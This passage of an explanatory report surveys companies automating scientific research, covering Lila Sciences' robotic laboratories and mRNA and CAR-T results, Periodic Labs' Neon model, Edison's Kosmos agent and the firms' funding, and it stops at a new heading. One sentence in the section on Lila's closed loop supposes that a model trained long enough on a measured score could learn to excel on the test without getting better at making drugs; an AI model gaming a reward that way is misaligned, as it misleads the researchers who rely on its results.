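# Lila Sciences and its competitors in automating scientific research

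## Who the competitors are and how they are funded

Lila Sciences is a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that connects AI models to robotic laboratories and aims to have them do research together in biology, chemistry and materials. Several other organisations, some only a year or two old, are also trying to have AI do much of scientists' work. They differ on how much of that work requires having their own laboratory. Lila and a younger company, Periodic Labs, are building laboratories. The nonprofit FutureHouse, its commercial spinout Edison Scientific, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started with software.

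### AI scientists, autonomous laboratories and the closed loop

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several steps of research itself. For example, it might read a few hundred papers, choose a hypothesis, test it against a dataset and propose the next experiment. It doesn't have to handle anything physical, but a chatbot that only summarises papers on request doesn't qualify. In an autonomous laboratory, robots run experiments that software has chosen. The term overstates the robots' independence, because people still supervise them or do the steps between machines. Lila still needed scientists to watch over its machinery in December 2025, according to *Lila Sciences* (Nangia, 2025), a company profile on the venture capital firm Contrary's research site.

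Suppose the aim is a better superconductor, a material that carries electricity without losing any of it as heat. The known ones work only in the cold, which, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained, keeps them out of data centres that would otherwise have a use for them. An AI proposes a compound of four elements and a recipe for making it. A robot weighs out the powders, mixes them and bakes them in a furnace. One instrument uses X-rays to identify the crystal that came out, and another measures electrical resistance as the sample cools. Say the resistance vanishes only at 230 degrees below zero Celsius, and the X-rays show that a third of the powder never reacted. Both facts go back to the AI, which changes the proportions and makes the furnace hotter for the next batch. This cycle, in which each result shapes the next experiment, is a closed loop. (The example is invented, but the method isn't: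 Periodic's first laboratory makes its materials from powders, according to Contrary Research.)

The unreacted powder is also useful, as a negative result. Journals seldom publish failed experiments, so a model trained only on the literature lacks data on most of them. Companies with laboratories hope to train on the failures as well. The measured temperature can also serve as a verifiable reward, a training signal based on whether an answer was right rather than on which answer people liked. Checking a new material requires a furnace, so it takes longer than checking a sum or a piece of code, which a computer can do in moments.

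### The organisations

Flagship Pioneering, a Massachusetts firm that starts and finances biotechnology companies (Moderna is the best known), formed Lila in 2023. It merged two of its own projects, one in materials and one in biology, whose teams had similar goals and wanted to hire the same people. Nangia lists seven founders, including Geoffrey von Maltzahn, the chief executive, and Flagship's head, Noubar Afeyan, who chairs the company. Lila worked in secret until March 2025. It calls its goal "scientific superintelligence", meaning an AI that surpasses people at the whole scientific method, and it calls its autonomous laboratories AI Science Factories.

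Periodic Labs has a narrower focus on the physical sciences, and its guiding goal is a high-temperature superconductor. Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led Google DeepMind's materials and chemistry team, founded it as a private company in 2025. According to Contrary Research, its commercial plan is to train a model that can design a superconductor in-house, then generalise the model into a product that advanced manufacturers would pay to use.

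FutureHouse is a San Francisco nonprofit that Sam Rodriques and Andrew White started in 2023, with money from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to build an AI scientist, mainly for biology. In November 2025 it spun out Edison Scientific, a for-profit company that sells access to its AI agents, including one called Kosmos. It did so largely because a nonprofit can accept gifts and grants but has no shares to sell to venture capital investors. Agents that work for hours on a single question are also expensive to run, and the total cost grows with the number of users. Edison could take on the commercial work and offer investors a stake, while FutureHouse remained a charity and continued research that has no obvious buyer.

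Google DeepMind is a research division inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its best-known scientific product is AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work. In 2021 Hassabis founded a sister company within Alphabet, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with AI. He runs both, but only Isomorphic has outside shareholders, and therefore funding rounds to compare with Lila's.

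For OpenAI and Anthropic, science is one use of a general product. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. A nonprofit foundation now controls its for-profit public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation but has no nonprofit parent. OpenAI worked with the drug companies Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic began giving scientists free use of its models in 2025, and that October it connected its model Claude to laboratory data tools such as those from 10x Genomics. Claude is very heavily used, and Nangia reports that scientific tasks made up 6.8 per cent of that use in September 2025. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, has since started his own company,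 Warp Sciences (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

### Funding rounds and valuations

A start-up's valuation can leave out the cash that investors are about to put in (pre-money) or include it (post-money), and reporters don't always specify which. Lila's reported $8.5 billion valuation is pre-money, so $2 billion of new cash would give it a post-money valuation of about $10.5 billion.

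| Date | Organisation | Amount | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lila, seed | $200 million | Not stated | Closed |
| March 2025 | Isomorphic | $600 million | Not stated | Closed |
| September 2025 | Lila, Series A, first part | $235 million | About $1.23 billion | Closed |
| September 2025 | Periodic, seed | $300 million | About $1.3 billion | Closed |
| October 2025 | Lila, Series A, second part | $115 million | Over $1.3 billion | Closed |
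| December 2025 | Edison | $70 million | Not stated | Closed |
| June 2026 (probable date) | Periodic, Series A | $750 million | $7.5 billion post-money | Listed as completed by a share-trading site |
| May 2026 | Isomorphic | $2.1 billion | Not stated | Closed |
| November 2026 | Isomorphic, Series C | $5 billion | Undisclosed; press reports of about $50 billion | Closed |
| June 2026 | Lila, Series B | About $2 billion | $8.5 billion pre-money | Talks only |

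Lila's confirmed total is $550 million. Flagship, which created the company, also led its seed round, according to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*. The Series A came in two parts. Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) put the valuation at roughly $1.23 billion in September, and Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reported a valuation above $1.3 billion a month later. The new cash may account for the whole rise, since adding $115 million to the September figure, if that figure was post-money, gives about $1.35 billion.

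The reported $8.5 billion valuation would be more than six times the one from October 2025, eight months earlier. It comes from Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. These people named the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) and NVentures, the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the anchor investors. Lila and CalPERS declined to comment. There seems to be no public report that the round closed, so its final size and terms are unknown, and Lila's last confirmed valuation is still the one from October 2025.

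In August 2025, Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI, DeepMind Staffers’ Startup Set for $1 Billion Value* (2025) reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a $200 million first round for Periodic at a $1 billion pre-money valuation. OpenAI had earlier agreed to lead, but Periodic decided that Andreessen Horowitz could offer more resources. The round had grown to $300 million by the time Periodic announced it on 30 September. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised on the round, listed Nvidia, Accel, Felicis and DST Global among the other investors, along with Eric Schmidt, Jeff Bezos and Google's Jeff Dean as individuals, but did not list OpenAI.

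The $7.5 billion valuation comes from a Forbes report. According to the news aggregator gentic.news, three sources told Forbes that Periodic was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million, led by AMP, the investment vehicle of former Andreessen Horowitz partner Anjney Midha. Some headlines said Periodic was "raising" at $7.5 billion, although the report described only talks. But Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a completed $750 million Series A from AMP at that valuation, dated 06/03/2026. In American format that is 3 June, which fits because the Forbes report came about eight months after the September seed round. Forge also lists 18,024,910 shares at $41.61 each, which comes to almost exactly $750 million. Figures that precise look more like a company filing than a rumour. Periodic therefore probably did raise money at $7.5 billion, and more than Forbes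 expected, though the company does not appear to have confirmed it. If it did, it has raised over $1 billion in total, compared with Lila's confirmed $550 million.

Both are much smaller than Isomorphic Labs, which announced a $5 billion round on 17 November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Alphabet invested again. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) puts the total of the company's three announced rounds at $7.7 billion. That is fourteen times the funding Lila has confirmed. Isomorphic did not disclose a valuation, and the figure of about $50 billion comes from a Bloomberg report published before the announcement, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026). Much of the money will go towards clinical trials, which companies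 such as Periodic will not have to fund.

### What the sources of money imply

Venture capital funds typically have about ten years to return money to their own investors, and they rely on a few successes to cover the losses on most of their companies. A steady business running experiments for hire would therefore be a poor result for the backers of Lila or Periodic, even if it advanced science, while a goal as large as "scientific superintelligence" suits them well. This funding model also means that investors value companies long before there are sales to judge by. Lila was only just admitting its first customers when it closed its Series A.

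The valuations also need to be discounted. Forge's listing gives Periodic's new shares a liquidation preference of one times the investment. If someone buys the company, the holders of these shares can take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. An investor with that protection can agree to a high price at less risk. The headline valuation applies that price to every share, including the unprotected ones that founders and employees typically hold, so it probably overstates what the whole company would sell for.

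Nvidia, which sells the kind of chips these companies need, has invested in both Lila and Periodic. Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's seed round and has now invested in Isomorphic. Backing competitors is sensible for an investor who believes in the field but can't tell which company will win, but it makes that investor's support weaker evidence for any one company's approach. Customers' money would be better evidence, and Lila has begun to attract some. Amazon has committed up to $100 million to a materials programme that pairs its researchers with Lila's AI and laboratories, according to Newsroom America.

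Pension and sovereign funds can usually invest more than a venture fund and wait longer for returns, which matters to a company that has to pay for buildings and instruments. Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila’s $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) lists the State of Michigan Retirement System and a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority among its backers. According to the announcement, Lila's investors together manage more than $2 trillion, but that total gives very little indication of how much they have invested in the company. A pension fund could lose a small stake in Lila with no noticeable effect on its retirees. If CalPERS does anchor a $2 billion round, it will have more at risk.

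Governments that support these companies can have aims of their own. Lila's backers include In-Q-Tel, which Dakota, a firm that sells data on investors, identifies as the CIA's venture fund, and Lila says its investors are convinced it has a role in national security. Isomorphic has taken money from the UK Sovereign AI Fund, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX. Massachusetts awarded Lila $1.9 million in tax incentives in return for a promise of over 100 life sciences jobs.

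Philanthropic donors expect no financial return, so a nonprofit such as FutureHouse can publish its methods without worrying about giving away its investors' advantage. But philanthropic funding is limited in scale. Even Edison, a company that can sell shares, raised $70 million, about an eighth of Lila's confirmed total.

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fund science out of much larger budgets, and none of them has a separate valuation for its science work. By Nangia's figures, OpenAI had raised $79 billion by December 2025 and Anthropic $33.7 billion, but nearly all of that was for general models, so neither sum is comparable to Lila's $550 million. A science team inside such a company inherits models and computing power that a start-up could not afford to build. The company can also fund work that brings no direct return. In October 2026, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI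 models of biology* (2026), Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta together put $300 million into a programme to produce biological data for AI models, which will be open to other researchers, presumably including competitors. But a science team must compete with the parent company's other products for staff and computing power, and executives can shrink it without asking any outside investor.

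## The case for owning the laboratory: Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs

Lila and Periodic are spending their investors' money on robots and furnaces because their founders think published text can't teach an AI enough about the physical world. When Fedus started Periodic, he estimated the internet's text at about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) and said the best models had already used all of it, according to *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. Excedr, which leases laboratory equipment, quotes Lila's von Maltzahn as saying that anyone who trains only on public data "hits a ceiling". According to the cloud provider AWS, he also believes that AI can't truly understand science until it can design, run and learn from real experiments.

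### The trouble with published data

Fedus set out the argument on an October 2026 podcast, which 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) summarises in Chinese. He began by asking why chatbots and coding agents took off before anything similar in science. OpenAI made ChatGPT useful partly by training it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Fedus thinks this training mostly captures style and intent, and is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Coding agents could learn from whether a program passes its tests, which is a verifiable reward. GitHub, where programmers share code, holds a huge number of such tests, and most sciences have no equivalent. AlphaFold did have good data, and Fedus attributes its success to the protein structures that biologists had collected over decades.

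Materials science has no such collection, in his view. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A paper may report only that a material was synthesised, leaving out how fast the furnace heated up, what the crucible was made of and many other choices that affected the result. And because journals publish so few negative results, a model trained on them would predict that far too many recipes work.

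Fedus argues that a superintelligent AI could survey everything people know, throw out the claims that don't fit together and run simulations, and still have several hypotheses about the world with no way to find out which is true. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but confirming that a new compound superconducts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen requires making the compound and cooling it down.

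This is a good argument for running new experiments, but a company could pay a contract laboratory to run them. The case for owning the laboratory depends more on recording the context of each experiment. Fedus wants a record of what the hypothesis was, how the experiment went and what came out. He thinks a set of simulation data from twenty years ago is almost useless on its own, because nobody can tell what its creators were trying to do or whether it worked. Periodic tried having its scientists wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory, but they didn't like it much, so the company switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks. A contract laboratory could probably keep records like these for a customer who paid enough, but changing what it records from one week to the next would be harder.

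### How Lila's closed loop works

Lila has described its loop in most detail for messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. An mRNA drug gets a patient's cells to make a protein, but enzymes typically break the mRNA down within minutes or hours. A longer-lasting version could work with fewer injections and lower doses.

According to Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), the loop starts when a scientist types a request in ordinary language, such as one for an extremely stable mRNA. The AI finds relevant sequences in Lila's database and designs candidates, each in effect a hypothesis that its sequence will be stable. It adjusts three parts of the molecule together. The front affects how readily the cell starts making protein, the middle encodes the protein, and the end affects how quickly the molecule breaks down.

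Even the middle section can be written in many ways, because most amino acids have several interchangeable spellings in the genetic code, about three on average. A protein of 165 amino acids can therefore be encoded by roughly 3 to the power of 165 sequences, a number with 79 digits. No laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them, so the AI scores thousands of designs and picks the most promising.

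Its choices then become protocols for the robots. Lila's AI Science Factories contain machines that dispense liquids, automated bioreactors and analytical instruments, according to Sacra. For mRNA, they synthesise the chosen sequences, put them into living cells and measure the outcome. The model trains on the results, including the failures, and also learns how large the measurement errors tend to be. The updated model designs the next round of experiments.

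Lila had tested more than 950,000 mRNA sequences by August 2026, about 17 times as many as a year earlier. It averaged roughly 17,000 a week over that year, so the robots must have tested them in large batches.

Each measurement can also serve as a verifiable reward. If the AI designs a sequence and half of the molecules are still intact after 20 hours, the score is 20 hours, and training makes the model more likely to produce designs that score well. But the score can mislead. One measurement may be wrong by several hours, so the robots have to repeat some tests, and a sequence that lasts in one type of cell may not last in another. A model that trains on the score for long enough may also learn to do very well on the test without getting better at making drugs.

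People still choose the problem, decide what to do with the answer, and do a fair amount of the work in between. Lila Sciences advertised for a *Senior / Principal Scientist, Cell Biology & Disease Modeling, Deep Science Lead* to select disease models and lead projects "from hypothesis through decision", with more than 30 per cent of the job in the laboratory. It also advertised for a *Senior Principal Scientist, Foundation Models*, a machine learning researcher who would steer the generation of data and work with laboratory scientists to interpret what the models produce. These tasks are large parts of the scientific method that Lila wants AI to master.

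### Stable mRNA and a CAR-T therapy

The first big result was for erythropoietin (EPO), a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. Lila Sciences reports that cells given its mRNA were making as much EPO on day 15 as cells given a benchmark mRNA made on day 2. In human liver cells, its sequences for five other proteins also lasted substantially longer than the benchmarks. Three of these proteins, including the clotting protein Factor IX, are of medical interest. The other two are a fluorescent protein and the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, which biologists use because they are easy to measure.

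Lila compared its designs with the best published sequences, including some from large drug companies. It couldn't test sequences that companies keep secret, so its lead over the industry's best may be smaller. But beating the best published sequences is fairly direct evidence for the data argument, since those would have been the best examples available to a model trained only on the literature.

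In July 2025 von Maltzahn asked whether the stable mRNA could improve CAR-T therapy, a treatment mainly for blood cancers. Doctors normally take T cells (a type of immune cell) out of the patient, give them a gene for a receptor that recognises the target, multiply them and put them back. This is slow and very expensive. The newer in vivo approach avoids the manufacturing by injecting tiny fat particles that carry mRNA for the receptor to T cells inside the body, which then make the receptor. They stop making it as the mRNA breaks down, so a more durable mRNA should keep them killing target cells for longer.

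Three Lila scientists took this on, none of whom had worked on CAR-T before. Their receptor recognises CD20, a protein found on B cells, including the cancerous ones in many lymphomas. They were testing designs in cell cultures within two weeks, then moved to mice and then gave the therapy intravenously to non-human primates. They measured success by how many B cells disappeared from the blood. With Lila's version, B cells fell close to zero by day 4 and were still that low on day 7. By day 14 they had recovered to 45 per cent of their starting level, against 146 per cent in the animals that received a competitor's version.

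Lila says the depletion lasted through day 14, which is generous given that its own chart shows nearly half the B cells back by then. The gap between 45 and 146 per cent is still big, but how convincing it is depends on the number of animals, and Lila gives neither that number nor the competitor's name. With only two or three in each group, one unusual monkey could account for much of the difference. Lila presented the work at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy but doesn't seem to have published a paper with the full data. The experiment also measured the loss of B cells, not whether tumours shrank.

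The speed may be the more impressive part. Lila says the project took under six months and estimates that it cost a tenth as much as a conventional programme would. *Thirteen designs versus a few hundred thousand*, from the anonymous newsletter Mentat, says von Maltzahn claimed it cost a few million dollars, and that accounts of the number of variants tested range from 200,000 to 300,000. But much of the spending had come earlier. The three scientists started with a large mRNA dataset and a working robotic laboratory, and an outside group would have to pay for both to repeat the project.

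### Catalysts and the Amazon contract

Outside biology, Lila's laboratories have produced and validated catalysts that contain no platinum-group metals, according to Sacra's *Lila retains stakes in discoveries*. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Platinum-group metals are very good catalysts, but they are scarce and expensive, so a cheap substitute would be valuable to makers of hydrogen and fuel cells. It would have to keep working for thousands of hours, though, and a factory would have to be able to make it by the tonne, neither of which a first laboratory test can establish.

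Amazon took this difficulty into account in its contract with Lila. The programme, Amazon Discovery Labs, began on 1 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), Amazon believes that many materials pass a laboratory test but then fail because they cost too much, wear out or can't be made in quantity. Amazon therefore counts a material as a discovery only once it works in the real world. A new coolant, for example, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre.

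The four starting problems are cooling data centres with less energy, finding lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport, developing coatings that let Amazon's packaging seal with heat, and dealing with the tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is designing the system so that other companies can use it too. It plans to open it to drugmakers and to chemical, energy and materials companies from the second half of 2027.

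It is unclear how much of Amazon's money will reach Lila. A Chinese financial news item, 东方财富网's *亚马逊将向AI初创公司Lila Sciences支付高达1亿美元 用于使用其平台* (2026), reports that Amazon will pay Lila up to $100 million to use its platform. Newsroom America describes the sum as a commitment to the programme, which could include Amazon's own costs. Some of the money will probably go back to Amazon, since AWS is Lila's main cloud provider.

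The terms also limit what Lila can gain from a success. An AWS manager said that all the findings and intellectual property will belong to Amazon, according to 中财网's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026), another Chinese report. Sacra had seen Lila's biggest opportunity in keeping a stake in its discoveries, through royalties or shares in spinouts, but with Amazon Lila seems to be selling a service. The contract's value to Lila may depend largely on whether it can train its models on the experimental results, which the reports don't mention. If von Maltzahn is right about data, the results from thousands of failed coolants could be worth more to Lila than a royalty on a successful one.

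### Periodic's narrower start

Periodic began with a single class of problem, materials, and a single method for its first laboratory, powder synthesis. Contrary Research describes the method as cheap and general, and chemists use it for a large fraction of solid materials. Fedus chose materials partly because the experiments are fairly quick, the measurements are reasonably clean and good physics simulators already exist for many of them. He also noticed that GNoME, the DeepMind materials project that Cubuk had worked on, didn't use language models. Periodic uses simulations to estimate which arrangements of atoms are stable, a language model to reason about what to try and how to make it, and its laboratory in Menlo Park, California, to test what happens.

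When Periodic announced its seed round in autumn 2025, the laboratory was producing data but the robots weren't yet running. "They will take a bit to train," Cubuk said in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*. A year later the laboratory was working around the clock. The company was somewhat surprised that its first shortage was in analysis. Fedus said its scientists were soon asking for help because they couldn't make sense of so much data.

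Periodic Neon, the company's first model, released in September 2026, is meant to relieve that shortage. It reads X-ray diffraction patterns, the usual way to find out what a furnace has produced. Crystals are made of regular layers of atoms, which deflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. If the layers are a distance d apart and the X-rays have wavelength λ, a bright peak appears where the beam is deflected by an angle of 2θ such that 2d sin θ is a whole multiple of λ. With a common laboratory wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, layers 0.2 nanometres apart deflect the beam by about 45 degrees. Every crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a series of peaks that can be used to identify it.

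A pure compound is fairly easy to identify from its peaks, but a new recipe often produces a mixture of several compounds whose peaks overlap. A materials scientist may then spend a long time with software, databases and old papers working out what is there. Until someone does, the AI can't learn much from the batch, even as a negative result.

Neon has about a trillion parameters. Periodic gave it further training on a mixture of scientific papers, code and its own experimental data, a collection that doubles in size every month. Periodic then used reinforcement learning (training by reward), which it found worked better after the model had learned the scientific material. The final training ran on at most 1,300 of Nvidia's H200 chips. 网易 contrasts this with the more than 100,000 newer chips used for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the 1,300 figure probably doesn't cover all the computing used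 to produce Neon. The stages Periodic describes normally follow a model's initial training on general text, which suggests that Neon builds on an existing model whose training isn't included in the count.

Periodic tested Neon on FrontierXRD, a set of 134 diffraction problems chosen because even experts find them hard. Neon solved 55.3 per cent of them, at a little over $4 per problem. GPT-6 Astra cost over $7 per problem and scored lower, though how much lower is unclear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost about the same as Astra and solved about 40 per cent. Neon also came first on 198 other problems, which Periodic acknowledges are easier. These involved combinations of elements that Periodic had kept out of the training data, so Neon hadn't simply memorised the answers.

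All the models used the same software tools, which Periodic had built, so the tools alone don't explain Neon's lead. But at a similar cost per problem, Periodic's tools gave a success rate 3.8 times that of a setup based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with standard diffraction software. A company without a laboratory could write tools like these.

It's also unsurprising that a model trained for one task beats general models at it. A better test of the data argument would compare Neon with a copy trained the same way but without the data from Menlo Park. If the copy did nearly as well on public and simulated patterns, the laboratory's data would have added little to this skill. Reading a pattern is also still several steps from finding a superconductor.

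### Breadth against focus

Lila works on a far wider range of problems. Besides mRNA and CAR-T, its projects have included quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), adhesives and cooling fluids, according to Web Directions' *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, a summary of an interview with two Lila scientists. The scientists said Lila's general model often outperforms models built for a single field. If so, each new project could benefit from earlier ones, and Lila could sell the same platform to a drug company and a packaging company.

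It isn't obvious why that should happen to any great extent. Some skills surely carry over, such as planning an experiment or spotting a faulty instrument. But the half-life of an mRNA in a liver cell has little to do with how well a coating seals a parcel, and each new field requires different instruments and knowledge of which measurements to trust. Periodic avoids most of this problem because nearly everything it makes in Menlo Park can go through the same few tests. But its first goal, a much better superconductor, may be out of reach, since nobody knows whether one exists among the compounds that powder synthesis can make. A model that learned a lot from a failed search could still be useful to a chipmaker, though it would be harder to sell.

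### The cost and slowness of experiments

Some experiments can't go faster, which limits both companies. Lila's primate test took 14 days to show how quickly the B cells came back, so a loop that waited for that result each time could run at most 26 times a year. More robots would let Lila test more designs in each round, but not run more rounds. Its new 270,000-square-foot AI Science Factory in Alewife, Massachusetts, which it plans to run day and night, will have the same limit.

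The usual solution is to learn from quick tests and save the slow ones for the few most promising candidates. Lila measures hundreds of thousands of sequences in cells and only a handful of therapies in animals. Periodic can run simulations before it uses a furnace, and its chips can stay busy during an experiment because the model can keep working on older results. This makes the loop practical, but the AI then learns mostly how to do well on the quick tests. Amazon's real-world rule is a useful check on that, but it can't provide much of a training signal, because testing a coolant in a data centre might take months and only a few will ever be tested there.

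Experiments may not always be the bottleneck. Periodic's small laboratory was soon producing data faster than its scientists could interpret them, and needed better software to keep up, although a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* had argued that the speed of human-led experimentation was holding these industries back. Once Periodic has that software, the furnaces may well become the constraint again, but for a time, a company with a better model and no furnaces would have had something Periodic needed.

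Lila may also make it easier for other companies to do without their own laboratories. It already runs experiments for customers, and Sacra's *Lila's Unified Automated R&D Platform* describes plans to sell subscriptions to Lila's automated laboratories. If the price is reasonable and customers can keep their data, a software company could buy the experiments it needs from Lila.

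## The case for building the software first: FutureHouse, Google DeepMind and the large AI companies

A lot of research needs no laboratory equipment. Scientists read papers, analyse existing data and decide what to test next, and software can help with all of this. FutureHouse, Edison and Google DeepMind began with these tasks and left most of the experiments to laboratories that already existed.

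### Why start with software

Existing data probably contain many findings that nobody has noticed, and looking for them is cheap. Edison launched Kosmos, its AI scientist, at $200 a run, which the launch announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), called a heavily discounted price. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that several drug companies, including Incyte, now use it. Edison can also install Kosmos on a company's own computers to analyze its internal results, which presumably include many failed experiments that Lila would have to repeat to learn from.

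The other argument is that general models improve faster than any one company's robots. When FutureHouse started, language models were bad at writing code, so its engineers built a set of tools for each scientific field. By 2026 the models wrote code so well that Edison dropped most of these tools and let the agents write whatever they needed. Edison got this improvement largely from other companies' work on language models.

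But its competitors got it too. If a general model can now do what Edison's hand-built tools did, a drug company might buy the general model instead.

### How Kosmos works

A scientist starts a run by supplying a dataset and a goal. In one early run, the dataset recorded gene activity in individual brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months. The goal was to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where the tangles of Alzheimer's disease first appear, are especially vulnerable to ageing.

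Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten tasks. Some agents write and run code to analyse the dataset while others search the literature. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, which Edison calls a world model, and Kosmos uses the record to set the next cycle's tasks. A language model can process only so much text at once, and earlier AI scientists tended to lose track of the investigation after a limited number of steps. The shared record lets about 200 agents contribute to one investigation even though none has read everything.

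In the mouse run, the analysis showed that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in entorhinal neurons than in similar neurons elsewhere, and that its activity there fell with age. The literature search identified the gene's product as a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine of them had declined as well. It proposed that one of the fats ends up on the outside of the neuron, where it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Consistent with this, the genes that microglia use to detect and engulf such cells had become more active in the dataset.

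The scientists who collected the data had missed this. The technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern in a second mouse dataset and a similar one in human cells from early Alzheimer's disease. But all of this evidence is about gene activity, and none of it shows a microglial cell eating a neuron. Edison was testing the idea in a laboratory when it announced the result.

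A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, its agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

The first version of Kosmos took one prompt and then worked alone, which wasn't always what users wanted. One person who asked whether it was safe to take two Claritin tablets in a day got a complex model of how the drug moves through the body. Since May 2026, Kosmos has discussed its approach with users before starting and accepted corrections while it worked.

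### How often it is right

Edison asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative, without showing them the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The experts judged 79.4 per cent of the statements to be supported. The rate was 85.5 per cent for statements about data analysis, 82.1 per cent for those about the literature and 57.9 per cent for synthesis, where Kosmos interprets its results.

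Those percentages are 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent, even if the three reports were typical. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does worse on synthesis because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This weakens the argument that software can choose what to test, since that choice depends on interpreting the last result correctly.

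Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who don't work for Edison, tested Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. They compared its results with randomly chosen genes, because a set of genes explains nothing if it predicts no better than a random set. One hypothesis was supported, one was uncertain and one was false. Three is a small sample, but this mix is roughly consistent with Edison's own figures.

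Each run produces three or four findings with about 25 claims apiece, so at Edison's measured error rate a scientist would have to find 15 to 20 wrong claims. The citations make each claim easier to check, but Mitchener and colleagues say that an expert still needs a long time to pick out the valuable discoveries.

### Six months in a day

Edison's best-known claim is that a Kosmos run does six months of a scientist's work in a day. The figure comes from asking seven scientists who had tried Kosmos how long they would have needed to reach the same findings. Their average answer was 6.14 months. Rodriques and Hinks admit such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks.

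One is a calculation of how long the same work would take a person. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each takes 375 hours, and 166 data analyses at two hours each take another 332. At 174 working hours a month, that comes to about four months. But a scientist who knew the field wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so the total measures the work Kosmos did, which may be much more than the work it saved.

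The better check uses three findings that people had already made and Kosmos reproduced. Each had taken people about four months, although Rodriques and Hinks don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on other things. One of the three had appeared online early enough that it could have been in the training data of Kosmos's language models. Edison repeated that run with older models and got the main results again.

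These are also runs that went well. Kosmos often follows irrelevant correlations, and Edison itself runs it several times on the same question. A fair estimate of the time saved would subtract the time spent on failed runs and checking, and leave out the time needed to collect the data, which Kosmos can't shorten.

### Was the SOD2 finding new?

Edison announced seven discoveries made with Kosmos and called four of them novel. One of the four concerns SOD2, a protein that protects cells from damaging forms of oxygen. Kosmos applied a method called Mendelian randomisation to public data and found that people with genetic variants that give them more SOD2 in their blood also have less scarring of the heart muscle. Parents pass on such variants more or less at random, so the protein itself may be protecting these people, rather than something about how they live.

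The novelty is open to dispute. Research in mice had already linked SOD2 to heart scarring, and an earlier genetic study of people had identified the gene using the same kind of heart scan. Edison's collaborators were also doing the analysis themselves. They told Kosmos which statistical packages to use, and they found an effect size of −0.26, compared with Kosmos's −0.23.

Mitchener and colleagues answer that the earlier human research showed a correlation, while Mendelian randomisation gives evidence of a cause. The difference is real but not huge, because the gene was already suspected of playing a role. In the technical report, SOD2 even appears under a heading about extra support for existing findings. Kosmos did suggest a new mechanism, in which one variant disrupts a binding site for a small regulatory RNA, but databases of predicted sites list none at that position.

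The SOD2 result is therefore good evidence that Kosmos can do a standard analysis competently, while the mouse-brain result is a better test of whether it can find things that people overlook.

### Robin and Google DeepMind's co-scientist

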